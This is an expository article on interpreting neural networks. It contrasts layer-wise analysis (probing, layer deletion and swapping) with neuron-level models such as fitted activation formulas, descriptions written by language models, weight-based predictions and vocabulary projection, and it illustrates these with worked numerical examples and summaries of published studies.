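# Neuron pairs and neuron-level models as alternatives to layer-wise analysis of neural networks

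## Neurons, layers and what a layer-wise analysis leaves out

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a picture or text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer contains small computing units called neurons, and a large language model has millions of them. Training sets the neurons' weights automatically, without anyone specifying what each neuron is for. Researchers who want to know how a trained network reaches its answers therefore have to choose a scale at which to study it. In layer-wise analysis, the smallest unit is the whole layer, and researchers study what information it holds or what happens when it is removed. A more ambitious approach is to build a neuron-level model, which is an explicit statement (a formula, a description or a small program) of when particular neurons are active and how they affect the output. The statement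 has to be precise enough to predict something.

Neurons seldom act alone, so much of this work concerns pairs and larger groups. "Neuron pairing" has no settled meaning. Some researchers compare a neuron's input weights with its own output weights. Others match two neurons in the same layer, or follow a connection from one neuron to another in a later layer. In the narrow sense, a neuron pair is two neurons explained together because their joint effect is simpler than the effect of either one alone.

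### The neuron as a formula

A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function and passes the result on. Write x for the list of inputs, w for the neuron's input weights and b for its bias, a constant that shifts the threshold. The activation is

a = ReLU(w · x + b)

where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. The neuron then multiplies a second vector, its output weights v, by the activation, and the product a·v goes into the input of whatever comes next. So w and b settle when the neuron is active, and v settles what follows from that.

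Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a small example with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and no bias computes 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. ReLU leaves positive sums unchanged, so the neuron's activation is 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, which ReLU turns into zero, so the neuron contributes nothing on this input.

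Most current language models, the Llama and Qwen families among them, use a gated neuron instead. It has two sets of input weights, g for the gate and w for the value, and multiplies the two results:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (w · x)

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Its output is close to its input when the input is large and positive, and close to zero when the input is large and negative. If g · x is 4 and w · x is −2, the neuron's activation is about −7.9. If g · x is −4 instead, the activation is only about 0.14. A ReLU neuron can only add a positive multiple of its output weights v, whereas a gated neuron can add a positive multiple on one input and a negative multiple on another. A description such as "this neuron is active on French text" is therefore incomplete without the sign of the activation.

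### Layers and the residual stream

A layer of neurons is a set of neurons that process the same input in parallel. Its output is the sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, sometimes plus a constant. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the word "layer" refers to two sublayers together. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens (the words and word fragments of the text), and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer contains the neurons.

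Both parts take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. If h is the stream at one token, a layer computes an attention output from h and adds it to h, then computes an MLP output from the result and adds that too. The only other step is a rescaling before each sublayer.

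A single MLP sublayer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. By the same paper's count, halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred times more neurons than dimensions have already written to the stream, and as many again in later layers have yet to read from it. A layer-wise study at that point sees only the sum of what all the earlier neurons wrote, and many different combinations of neuron outputs could produce the same sum.

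### Why neurons are a natural place to look

A neuron's activation and, say, the 17th coordinate of the residual stream are both single numbers that anyone can record. The reason to study the neuron is that its activation is not arbitrary, unlike the stream's coordinates.

Suppose we rotate every vector in the stream by a fixed rotation R. If we also rotate every neuron's input weights, each weighted sum stays the same, because (Rw) · (Rh) = w · h. If we rotate the output weights, the embeddings and the final read-out to match, the network computes the same function, even though every coordinate of the stream now holds a different number. Nothing in the architecture makes the old coordinates preferable to the new ones.

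The same trick fails just after the nonlinearity, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. If two neurons have weighted sums of 1 and −1, ReLU gives (1, 0). Rotating the pair (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. Renumbering the neurons still preserves what the network computes, as does doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights, but blending two neurons together does not. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis or natural basis.

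In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested the rotation argument on a language model with 200 million parameters, after replacing its normalisation step with one that treats all directions alike. On average, random rotations raised the loss by a tiny fraction of the baseline of about 3.02 nats, and by less than the differences between training runs with different random seeds.

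If the stream's coordinates were arbitrary in practice as well as in theory, large values would spread evenly over them, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah undertook their study because they don't. In the 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that at some point exceeded a threshold only extreme values reach. The researchers ruled out the normalisation step as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding error, and provisionally attributed the pattern to Adam, the optimiser that most developers use for training. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, so training depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains that rotating a network's parameters, training it and then undoing the rotation produces the same model as ordinary training under plain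 stochastic gradient descent, but a different one under Adam. However, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah also trained models with a random rotation inserted at every read and write, and these performed as well as the ordinary one, which suggests that the odd coordinates are a by-product of training that the model does not need.

A natural basis makes it reasonable to look at single neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that each one has a clear meaning. According to *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, another online post, a network with fewer features to represent than neurons is under strong pressure to give each feature its own neuron, but a network with more features than neurons cannot do so. Large language models mostly seem to have more features than neurons, which is why many of their neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

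### Switching units off

Activations show when a neuron is active. To find out whether that activity matters, researchers use ablation. They replace the neuron's activation with another value, let the rest of the network run, and measure how the output changes. The replacement is usually 0 (zero ablation), the neuron's average activation over a dataset (mean ablation), or its activation on a different input (resampling ablation). These methods can disagree, since a neuron whose activation stays near one nonzero value may look important under zero ablation and unimportant under mean ablation.

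Feucht and Bau describe a network that classifies photographs by scene. One of its units responds to snow, and zeroing that unit alone lowered accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10%.

The residual stream makes it just as easy to ablate a whole layer. A layer only adds to the stream, so a researcher can skip the addition and pass the stream to the next layer unchanged. This zero-ablates everything the layer writes, from both attention and neurons.

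### What happens when a layer is the smallest unit

Probing is the least invasive layer-wise method. A researcher records a layer's activation vectors on many inputs and trains a small classifier on them, for example to distinguish German text from other text. If the classifier does well, the layer carries the information needed for that distinction. An ordinary linear probe on the full vector can adjust its weights to compensate for any rotation of the vector, so its accuracy does not show which neurons carry the information. It also does not show whether any later computation uses the information.

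Deleting or swapping layers does test whether a model uses them. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad and colleagues, 2024) deleted single layers of language models, or swapped neighbouring ones, while the models were running and without retraining them. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original top-1 prediction accuracy, which is how often the token they rank most probable is the correct next token. Changes to the early and final layers did the most damage, while changes to the middle layers seemed to have little effect.

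Lad and colleagues proposed four stages of inference based on this pattern. In the first, which they call detokenization, early layers combine neighbouring tokens into larger units, such as a word that the tokeniser had split. In the second, feature engineering, the model refines information about the task and the things under discussion. In the third, prediction ensembling, it turns its hidden states into plausible next tokens. In the fourth, residual sharpening, the last layers suppress what is irrelevant to the final answer.

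The stages are a useful description, but the deletion curve alone could not have established them because it shows only where damage is large or small. To find out what the later stages do, the study sorted individual neurons by which tokens their output weights promote or suppress. "Prediction neurons", which raise a few specific tokens, appear around the network's midpoint and peak at roughly 85% of the way through. "Suppression neurons", which lower specific tokens, are densest in the final layers. In a side experiment, probes trained to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing" did better with any group of the best neurons than with a single neuron. The stages remain a hypothesis about average behavior, and the researchers acknowledge that averaging over many tokens may hide effects on particular kinds of token.

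Results from 2026 support the basic finding and show its limits. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that GPT-2-Medium, a 24-layer model from 2019, keeps 96.6% of its baseline accuracy on six benchmarks when layer 5 is removed, but only 62.5% when layer 0 is removed. Layer 5 was chosen because exchanging it with another layer barely altered the output. Across all 276 pairs of layers, however, the damage from a swap only modestly predicted the damage from a removal, so the two interventions can't be used interchangeably to measure a layer's redundancy. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) tested 31 layers of LLaMA-2-7B and found 21 whose individual removal raises perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by less than 0.5. Removing layer 12 raises it the least, by 0.22.

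That result concerns deletions made one at a time, and deleting several components together can have a different effect. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) tested this on LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. With eight layers skipped, no two of them adjacent, the model kept 94% of its baseline score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. When the skipped layers could be consecutive, it kept 40%, and on the programming test HumanEval the figure fell from 60% to 8%. A layer that seems dispensable when skipped alone may be needed when its neighbour is also missing. Single deletions cannot reveal this, and there is no reason to expect that they would for neurons.

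*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measures how layers affect each other as well as the output. The researchers ran Llama 3.1 70B on a prompt and recorded what each layer added to the residual stream. They then ran the prompt again with one layer skipped and computed how much each later layer's contribution changed relative to its original size. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed later contributions considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. When they skipped a second-half layer only at earlier tokens, the computation at later tokens barely changed. But the late layers were about as important as the early ones for the token being predicted. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mostly adjusts the current prediction and does not compute intermediate results for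 later layers to reuse.

They also replaced the stream at one token with its average over many examples, a form of mean ablation, to see how deep into the network the model still depended on that token. In arithmetic problems, every token mattered until about the middle of the network and little after that. Later steps of a calculation used no more depth than earlier ones. Most of these measurements use only ten examples from GSM8K, but the researchers repeated the main ones on other Llama and Qwen models. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) finds a similar decline with depth in models trained on protein sequences, even one with only 35 million parameters.

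Layer-wise analysis can show at what depth a computation happens, but not what the computation is. For example, it can show that layer 20 changes the contribution of layer 31 without identifying which of layer 20's thousands of neurons are responsible or what they respond to.

### Half a layer at random

An older experiment on image classifiers tested parts of layers rather than whole layers. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) trained three copies of a small network, each on a different set of ten image classes: handwritten digits, cursive Japanese characters and items of clothing. Each copy had three convolutional layers of 64 filters and two further layers of 512 neurons. (A convolutional filter slides over the whole image, and researchers usually count the filter as the unit.) The team switched off up to half of the units in one layer,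 picked at random. Smaller cuts changed accuracy very little, so they settled on half, repeated the draw 100 times and recorded the average change for each class.

Ablating the first convolutional layer of the Japanese-character network reduced accuracy on one class by 30.9 percentage points and on another by 0.4. A single accuracy figure for the layer would have hidden this difference. Another common layer-wise measure is how well the classes separate in each layer's activations. Here the damage was visible only in the output layer, where the misclassified images lost their clusters. Separation stayed about the same in the layers before it.

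Meyes and colleagues tried to explain the unevenness by how hard each class was to begin with. The correlations were 0.6 in the Japanese-character network, 0.48 for clothing and 0.26 for digits, but with only ten classes, none was statistically significant. They also found that the neurons most selective for a class were often not the ones most active on it, and that ablating a few units improved accuracy on one clothing class. They concluded that no single measure captures a unit's role, and pointed out that ablating one unit cannot show whether it matters by itself or as part of a path through several others.

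### Two neurons that cancel

A layer's total output can hide large contributions from its individual neurons. Suppose the residual stream at some token is h = (4, 5), and the model answers "yes" if the first number is larger and "no" if the second is. One layer has two active neurons, each with activation 3. Their output weights are v = (2, −1) and −v = (−2, 1), so they write (6, −3) and (−6, 3), and the layer's total is (0, 0).

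| Removed | Stream afterwards | Lead of "no" over "yes" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (4, 5) | 1 | no |
| The whole layer | (4, 5) | 1 | no |
| Only the neuron writing +v | (−2, 8) | 10 | no |
| Only the neuron writing −v | (10, 2) | −8 | yes |

Deleting the layer changes nothing, so a layer-wise study would classify it as redundant. The size of the layer's contribution, which Csordás and colleagues also use as a first measure of importance, is zero. A probe trained on the layer's output would also find nothing. Yet removing either neuron alone changes the stream a lot, and removing one of them flips the answer.

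The table also shows that the interaction term for the same two neurons can change with the measurement. This term is the effect of ablating both neurons together minus the sum of their separate effects. Measured by the lead of "no", the separate effects are +9 and −9 and the joint effect is 0, so the interaction term is 0. Measured in wrong answers, assuming "no" is correct, the separate effects are 0 and 1 and the joint effect is 0, so the interaction term is −1.

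Two neurons with opposite output weights, v and −v, would do nothing if they always cancelled, but they can cancel on some inputs and be useful on others. Suppose one neuron's activation follows the brightness of the left half of an image and the other's follows the brightness of the right half. The layer then writes the difference, (a₁ − a₂)v, which is a useful comparison. On a test set of evenly lit photographs, the difference is always zero and deleting the layer has no effect, so the layer looks idle. What the pair does becomes visible only on other images, or when the two activations are examined before they are added. Randomly ablating half the layer does not settle whether the pair is idle, because about half the draws remove exactly one of the two neurons, the rest remove both or neither, and the average mixes these cases.

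An invented example can't show how often large models contain such pairs, but subtraction itself is fairly common. Csordás and colleagues found that, over much of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, a layer's output tends to point against the residual stream it is added to. Lad and colleagues counted suppression neurons, which lower the logits of tokens that other neurons promote.

### What the layer level is good for

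Layer-wise analysis is still reasonable, partly because it takes much less compute than neuron-level analysis. LLaMA-2-7B has 32 layers, so deleting them one at a time takes 32 runs per input. Each layer has 11,008 neurons, so doing the same for every neuron takes about 352,000 runs per input.

Layer-wise analysis also covers the entire network. Deleting a layer removes both its attention and its neurons, including the parts nobody understands, whereas a neuron-level account usually describes only a small selection of neurons. Layer deletion works whether or not individual neurons are interpretable. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had found few interpretable neurons in language models, even though MLP sublayers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. That difficulty later led many researchers to use sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks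 that re-express activations as a larger set of rarely active features.

Layer-wise analysis also has a practical use. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, physically removing four layers made the model run 1.22 times as fast, and getting this speedup doesn't require knowing what those layers did.

LLaMA-2-7B contains about 62 billion pairs of neurons, far too many to ablate one by one. Finding the pairs that matter therefore requires a way to predict from the weights and activations which neurons are worth testing together.

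## Predicting when a neuron is active

The first half of a neuron-level model is a rule that predicts from the input how active a neuron will be. A useful rule bases this prediction on something a person can recognise in the input, such as the size of a number or the dialect of a text. Running the network alone gives the activation only for inputs that somebody has tried. The neuron's own formula covers every input, but it uses the coordinates of the residual stream, which mean little to a reader.

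### A formula fitted to each neuron

Such rules are easiest to find in arithmetic, because the inputs are already numbers. One researcher trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to subtract two-digit numbers. Given "46−16=", it has to produce the sign of the answer and then its size. The researcher studied how the network chooses the sign.

The quantity to predict was each neuron's pre-activation, which is the weighted sum before ReLU. For two numbers a and b, the researcher fitted a straight line with two constants:

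n(a, b) = c₁(a − b) + c₂

For neuron 17, the fit gave c₁ = −0.024 and c₂ = 0.126. For 20 − 70, the formula gives 1.2 + 0.126 = 1.326, so the neuron is active. For 70 − 20, it gives −1.074, which ReLU turns into zero. The line crosses zero at a − b = 5.25, so under the formula neuron 17 is active for every negative answer and, very weakly, for zero and positive answers below 5.25.

The difference comes from the attention heads, which carry the numbers to the neuron. One head attends only to a and another only to b. They pass the numbers on with slopes of opposite sign, so the sum of their outputs grows with b − a. Two more heads do the same less cleanly.

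Other neurons rise and fall periodically as the numbers grow, and their fitted slope is close to zero. The researcher counted a neuron as relevant to the sign if the absolute value of c₁ was larger than 0.001, and 270 of the 512 neurons met this threshold.

| Intervention | Loss on the sign | Accuracy on the sign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.068 | 98.5% |
| The 270 relevant neurons set to zero | 3.79 | 12.7% |
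| The other 242 neurons set to zero | 0.069 | 98.5% |
| All 512 pre-activations replaced by their fitted lines | 0.080 | 97.9% |

The two ablations show that the slope picked out the right group of neurons, but they would have given the same results if the true rule were not a straight line. The last row tests the formula itself by replacing everything the neurons read from the input with two constants per neuron. This lowers accuracy on the sign by only about 0.6 points.

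The 12.7% accuracy is oddly low, though. A plus sign is correct for 50.5% of all possible inputs, so a network that always answered "plus" would be right four times as often. Setting 270 neurons to zero must have done more than remove information about which number is larger. It probably also removed a constant contribution that normally makes "plus" the default answer, a kind of side effect that mean ablation avoids.

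*Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing hypotheses about what happens inside a network, includes a general form of this replacement test. It splits the real activation into the prediction and a residual, and the hypothesis is that only the prediction carries important information. It also notes that someone could cheat by using a lookup table of the real activations as the "prediction", which would leave no residual but explain nothing. The fitted line avoids this problem because it has only two constants, while a table would need an entry for every pair of numbers.

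Even so, the formula models these neurons only for predicting the sign. Many of them combine a linear trend with a periodic one, which probably helps to produce the digits of the answer. Replacing the combination with a straight line preserves the sign, but there is no reason to think the network would still produce the correct digits.

Periodic formulas turn out to work in a model trained on ordinary text. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) examines GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, on prompts of the form a + b. The pre-activations of its important neurons vary periodically with a, with b and with their sum, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A wave of period 10 depends only on the last digit, and a wave of period 2 separates odd from even. The formula for a neuron adds up one expression for each of t = a, t = b and t = a + b:

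c·t + Σ c_T · cos(2π(t − d_T)/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each of the three expressions has its own nine constants, so a neuron needs 27.

GPT-J has more than 440,000 neurons, too many to test one at a time. The researchers estimated each neuron's effect from gradients and kept the top 1%, or 4,587 neurons. With all the others mean-ablated, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. When they replaced the kept neurons' pre-activations with the values from the formula, the model achieved roughly 75% of its performance with the real pre-activations. The formulas therefore account for most of the input to these neurons, but clearly not all of it. They also don't explain how GPT-J turns separate waves in a and b into waves in a + b. The researchers suspect that it uses a trigonometric identity but could not isolate the step.

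### Descriptions that another model turns into activations

Most neurons in a language model respond to features of text that have no numerical scale, so their activations cannot be predicted by fitting a curve. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI predicted activations from verbal descriptions instead. They studied neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and used the much larger GPT-4 both to write the descriptions and to test them.

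First, GPT-4 reads passages on which the neuron was highly active, together with the activation at each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 gets five passages of 64 tokens each. It then simulates the neuron by predicting its activation at every token of some new text, given only the description and that text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated.

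Correlation does not involve the network's output, so Bills and colleagues also devised a check that does. They put the simulated activations into GPT-2 XL in place of the real ones and measured how far its next-token probabilities moved. For comparison, they measured the same shift under mean ablation. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is

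ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the altered and original outputs, averaged over tokens and texts. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. A perfect simulation scores 1, one that distorts the output as much as mean ablation does scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Because the check takes a lot of compute, Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

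A neuron can score high on either measure and still have little effect on the output. If mean ablation moves the output by 0.0001 and the simulated activations move it by 0.00001, the ablation score is 0.9. A neuron with a thousand times the effect also scores 0.9 if its simulated activations move the output a tenth as much as mean ablation does. D(mean) measures the neuron's importance, but dividing by it removes that information from the score.

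Most of the scores were low. OpenAI's announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had a description scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Scores were lower in deeper layers and fell sharply as the model under study got larger.

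Polysemantic neurons are one likely reason. Bills and colleagues also searched for combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could describe well, and those in layer 10 scored 0.718 on average. This supports the idea that single neurons are often the wrong thing to describe, although the search was designed to maximise that score. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) notes that a high score may reflect the simulating model's skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the description.

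A description's predictions can correlate highly with a neuron's activations and still miss most of the tokens on which the neuron is active, because strong activations dominate the correlation. For example, suppose a neuron has activation 10 on two tokens out of a hundred, 0.5 on forty others and 0 on the rest. A description that predicts the two strong activations exactly and 0 everywhere else has a correlation of 0.98, but it misses 40 of the 42 active tokens, which account for half of the neuron's total activation. The procedure makes this error more likely because GPT-4 writes its description after seeing only the passages where the neuron activates most strongly.

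*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests GPT-4's descriptions against a stricter standard, under which a neuron should be active on every text that fits its description and on no others. Even the most confident descriptions did not meet this standard. Intervening on the neurons also gave no evidence that the model used them to represent the concepts described.

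### What has improved since 2025

The most direct way to handle polysemantic neurons is to write more than one description for each. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list every plausible trigger in the passages that strongly activate a neuron. It then splits the list into single conditions and groups those with similar meanings. It rewrites each group's description several times, based on how well earlier versions predicted the activations. Improvement levels off after about five rounds.

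The method found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in two smaller models. Average correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model and layer, and the rewriting step accounted for 0.05 to 0.10 of that. These figures aren't comparable with the much lower 0.147 from 2023, because the models differ and Liu and colleagues optimise each description for one group of strongly activating passages. Their method addresses the mixture of meanings but does little about the weak activations.

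Differences in scoring can make progress hard to judge. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which studies sparse autoencoder features, attributes most of the variation in such scores to pipeline choices. Some researchers now use broader tests. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) scores descriptions of neurons in image classifiers on a full test set of 10,000 images, so wrongly predicting activity also lowers a description's score.

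The 2023 descriptions also covered only a neuron's input, not its effect on the output. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron active on full stops, which might make a capital letter more likely to come next or help keep a count of sentences. *ADAG* (2026) gives each group of neurons two descriptions, one of the text that activates it and one of the continuations it promotes or suppresses. A simulator uses the second description to rate possible continuations from −10 to 10, so the output description can be tested too.

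The hardest test so far is whether activations predicted from descriptions can replace the real ones in a network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained a transcoder, a wider substitute for the layer's MLP, and used its units instead of the original neurons. The transcoder has 32,768 units, of which at most 32 are active at any token. Llama 3 8B then used each unit's description and the text to estimate how active the unit should be on a scale from zero to ten. Paulo and Belrose rescaled these estimates to match the usual spread of real activations and put them into the network.

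When they replaced every unit in this way, the loss rose about as much as when they set the MLP's output to zero, so the descriptions as a set were of almost no use to the model. The main cause was false alarms. At each token, the estimates were wrong for about 20% of the roughly 32,700 units that should have been silent, which produced about 6,500 false alarms against 32 real activations. The rescaling removed many of the false alarms, but also many correct predictions.

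Llama 3 8B is a weak simulator by today's standards, and a stronger one might do better, but Paulo and Belrose calculate that even 99% specificity would leave about 320 units active by mistake. A description can tell a human reader roughly what a unit does and still be far too vague to replace the unit.

### Predictions from the weights

Descriptions based on a neuron's activations depend on which text researchers ran through the model. In a transformer's first layer, researchers can avoid most of this dependence by studying the weights. The residual stream starts out holding only the tokens and their positions, so there is no earlier computation to account for.

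Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, uses this to predict how the surrounding text affects the first-layer neurons of GPT-2 Small. The difficulty lies in attention. A head gives every token up to the current one a share of its attention, and the share of token i is approximately

posᵢ · contentᵢ / Σⱼ posⱼ · contentⱼ

The factor pos depends on the token's position, and content depends on which token it is. Both come from the weights. The denominator is the problem because it sums over every token in the text, so each token's influence depends on all the others.

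Some heads spread their attention over a long stretch of text and depend only weakly on its words. Their denominator is an average over many tokens, so it varies little between texts of the same kind. Gibson therefore measures it once, on a single "calibration text", and treats it as a constant. Each word in the vocabulary then makes a fixed positive or negative contribution to each neuron. The prediction combines six heads and is a sum of these contributions, weighted by position.

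Sorting the vocabulary by contribution shows what a neuron responds to. For neuron 704, the largest positive contributions come from tokens such as "favour", "centre", "London" and "NHS", and the most negative from "color", "mom", "Texas" and "baseball". The neuron is active on Commonwealth English but not on American English. It was not active anywhere in the calibration text, so searching that text's activations would have missed it. Gibson found hundreds of context-sensitive neurons this way, and all the experiments together took less than ten minutes on a single graphics processor.

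Gibson compared the predictions with the real contributions of the six heads on 1,000 random web texts. The median correlation was 0.9485, and the median fraction of variance unexplained was 0.1426. A correlation that high would normally leave only about 0.10 unexplained. The difference suggests that some predictions rise and fall with the real contributions but are too large or too small, an error that doesn't lower the correlation.

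For example, the method consistently underestimates how much the Bible raises the activation of one neuron that responds to religious texts. Very common words such as "the" are unusually frequent or rare in the Bible, which moves the denominator away from its calibrated value. Program code also shifts the denominator for some heads. Gibson suggests calibrating on a text of the same kind, which would help only if the researcher already knows what kind of text the model will process.

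The prediction also leaves out the other heads and the direct effect of the current token, which Gibson held fixed by putting the word "the" at each position tested. The method has not gone beyond the first layer. It suits models that add a position vector to each token, as GPT-2 does. Most current models, including Llama and Qwen, instead rotate vectors inside each head according to position. A head in such a model could give one word more weight than another at even positions and do the reverse at odd ones, so a word might not have a single fixed contribution.

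For deeper layers, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, multiply a neuron's weights by the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens, which gives one number per token in the vocabulary. In neurons with a single clear meaning, a few related tokens tend to have extreme values while the rest stay near zero. Kurtosis, a standard measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, captures this pattern.

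Most neurons lack the pattern because they mix several meanings. The method, called ROTATE, looks for a vector that has higher kurtosis but is close to the neuron's weights. It then hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, up to 50 times per weight vector. Each vector it finds, called a vocabulary channel, should correspond to one meaning.

For each channel of a neuron's gate weights, a language model wrote 40 texts that matched the channel's description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the neuron's peak activation was significantly higher on the matching texts. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, 71% of channels passed, against 49% for the best method based on sparse autoencoders and 25% for a random baseline. In layer 4 of the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 46%, 34% and 17%. The test is fairly lenient, since it requires only a higher average, not the right activation on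 each text.

Avrahamy and colleagues also merged the channels into one description per neuron. In head-to-head comparisons, these descriptions won two to three times as often as descriptions based on strongly activating text. The search for channels uses no text, but the model that wrote the descriptions was given each channel's top tokens and its top activating examples from a collection of two million tokens.

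Subtracting a single channel from the neuron's input weights suppressed the matching activations and left the others largely unchanged, so the channels help determine when the neuron is active. Whether that activity affects the rest of the network depends on the neuron's output weights.

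## Reading a neuron's effect from its input and output weights

An active neuron adds a multiple of its output weights v to the residual stream. These weights don't change after training, so researchers can study them without running any text through the model. But v has hundreds or thousands of coordinates that mean little by themselves, so researchers usually begin by translating it into words.

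### Projecting output weights onto the vocabulary

A transformer ends by comparing the residual stream with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. The dot product is the token's logit, and the model converts the logits into probabilities. The token vectors are the columns of a matrix U, called the unembedding. Whatever a neuron adds to the stream eventually meets this matrix, so we can apply it to the output weights alone:

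z = vU

Vocabulary projection produces a vector z with one number per token. Each number is the amount that one unit of the neuron's activation adds to that token's logit, ignoring the rescaling that most models apply just before the read-out.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, the vocabulary has three tokens, and a neuron has output weights v = (2, −1). If the tokens start out equally likely, the neuron changes their probabilities as follows.

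| Token | Vector in U | Score in z | Probability at activation 0.5 | Probability at activation −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 42% | 9% |
| coffee | (1, 0) | 2 | 54% | 7% |
| car | (−1, 1) | −3 | 4% | 84% |

A ReLU neuron with these weights can only promote hot drinks, but a gated neuron can also promote "car" because its activation can be negative. Only differences between the scores matter, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

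*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a causal test of such a reading. The output weights of one neuron in layer 10 of a small transformer project onto the token "around". To activate the neuron, the researchers added a vector along its input weights to the residual stream at layer 8. The neuron's activation rose by 24.1 standard deviations, and "around" moved from rank 1,116 to rank 32 among the possible next tokens. With the neuron ablated, the same addition moved "around" only from rank 981 to 869, so about 90% of the effect had passed through the neuron. Across twelve neurons the share was 86%, but it was 55% when the researchers estimated the direction from activations instead of taking it from the weights. The experiment shows that activating a neuron through its input weights can promote the word its output weights predict, although a rise of 24 standard deviations is far outside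 the neuron's normal range.

The projection is most reliable near the end of a network. In earlier layers the stream is not yet close to the form that U decodes, so Avrahamy and colleagues ran their main tests of vocabulary channels on middle-to-late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The channels also beat a random baseline in tests at all depths, with the largest gains in the middle and later layers.

### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

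A neuron that promotes "again" could be responding to signs that "again" is coming, or to something unrelated. Its output weights cannot distinguish these cases, but comparing them with its input weights can. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, pair the two vectors within each neuron and compute their cosine similarity:

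cos(w, v) = (w · v) / (|w| |v|)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Take a ReLU neuron with input weights w = (1, 0) and no bias, and let the stream be (3, 1). The activation is 3, and the effect depends on the output weights:

| Output weights v | cos(w, v) | Stream afterwards | What happens to the direction the neuron read |
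|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 1 | (4.5, 1) | It grows |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.6 | (3.9, 2.2) | It grows, and something new appears beside it |
| (0, 0.5) | 0 | (3, 2.5) | It stays the same |
| (−0.5, 0) | −1 | (1.5, 1) | It shrinks |

Gerstner and Schütze call a neuron with a clearly positive cosine an enrichment neuron and one with a clearly negative cosine a depletion neuron. They chose "enrichment" over "increase" because real neurons resemble the second row more than the first. For example, a neuron might respond to Ireland and add Dublin if the model represents the two with similar directions.

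### Why gated neurons need more than one cosine

The cosine cos(w, v) alone does not determine what a gated neuron does, because the neuron's activation, SiLU(g · x) × (w · x), depends on its gate weights g as well as its value weights w. To illustrate this, we can compare two possible gates for a neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0.1, 0), for which the cosine is 1.

With g = (0, 1), the neuron amplifies the first coordinate whatever its sign, provided the second is large. An input of (3, 4) gives an activation of about 11.8, which moves the first coordinate from 3 to 4.18, and an input of (−3, 4) gives about −11.8, which moves it from −3 to −4.18. With g = (1, 0), the neuron amplifies the first coordinate only when it is positive. It raises the first coordinate of (3, 4) to 3.86 but barely changes that of (−3, 4), because the gate is nearly shut.

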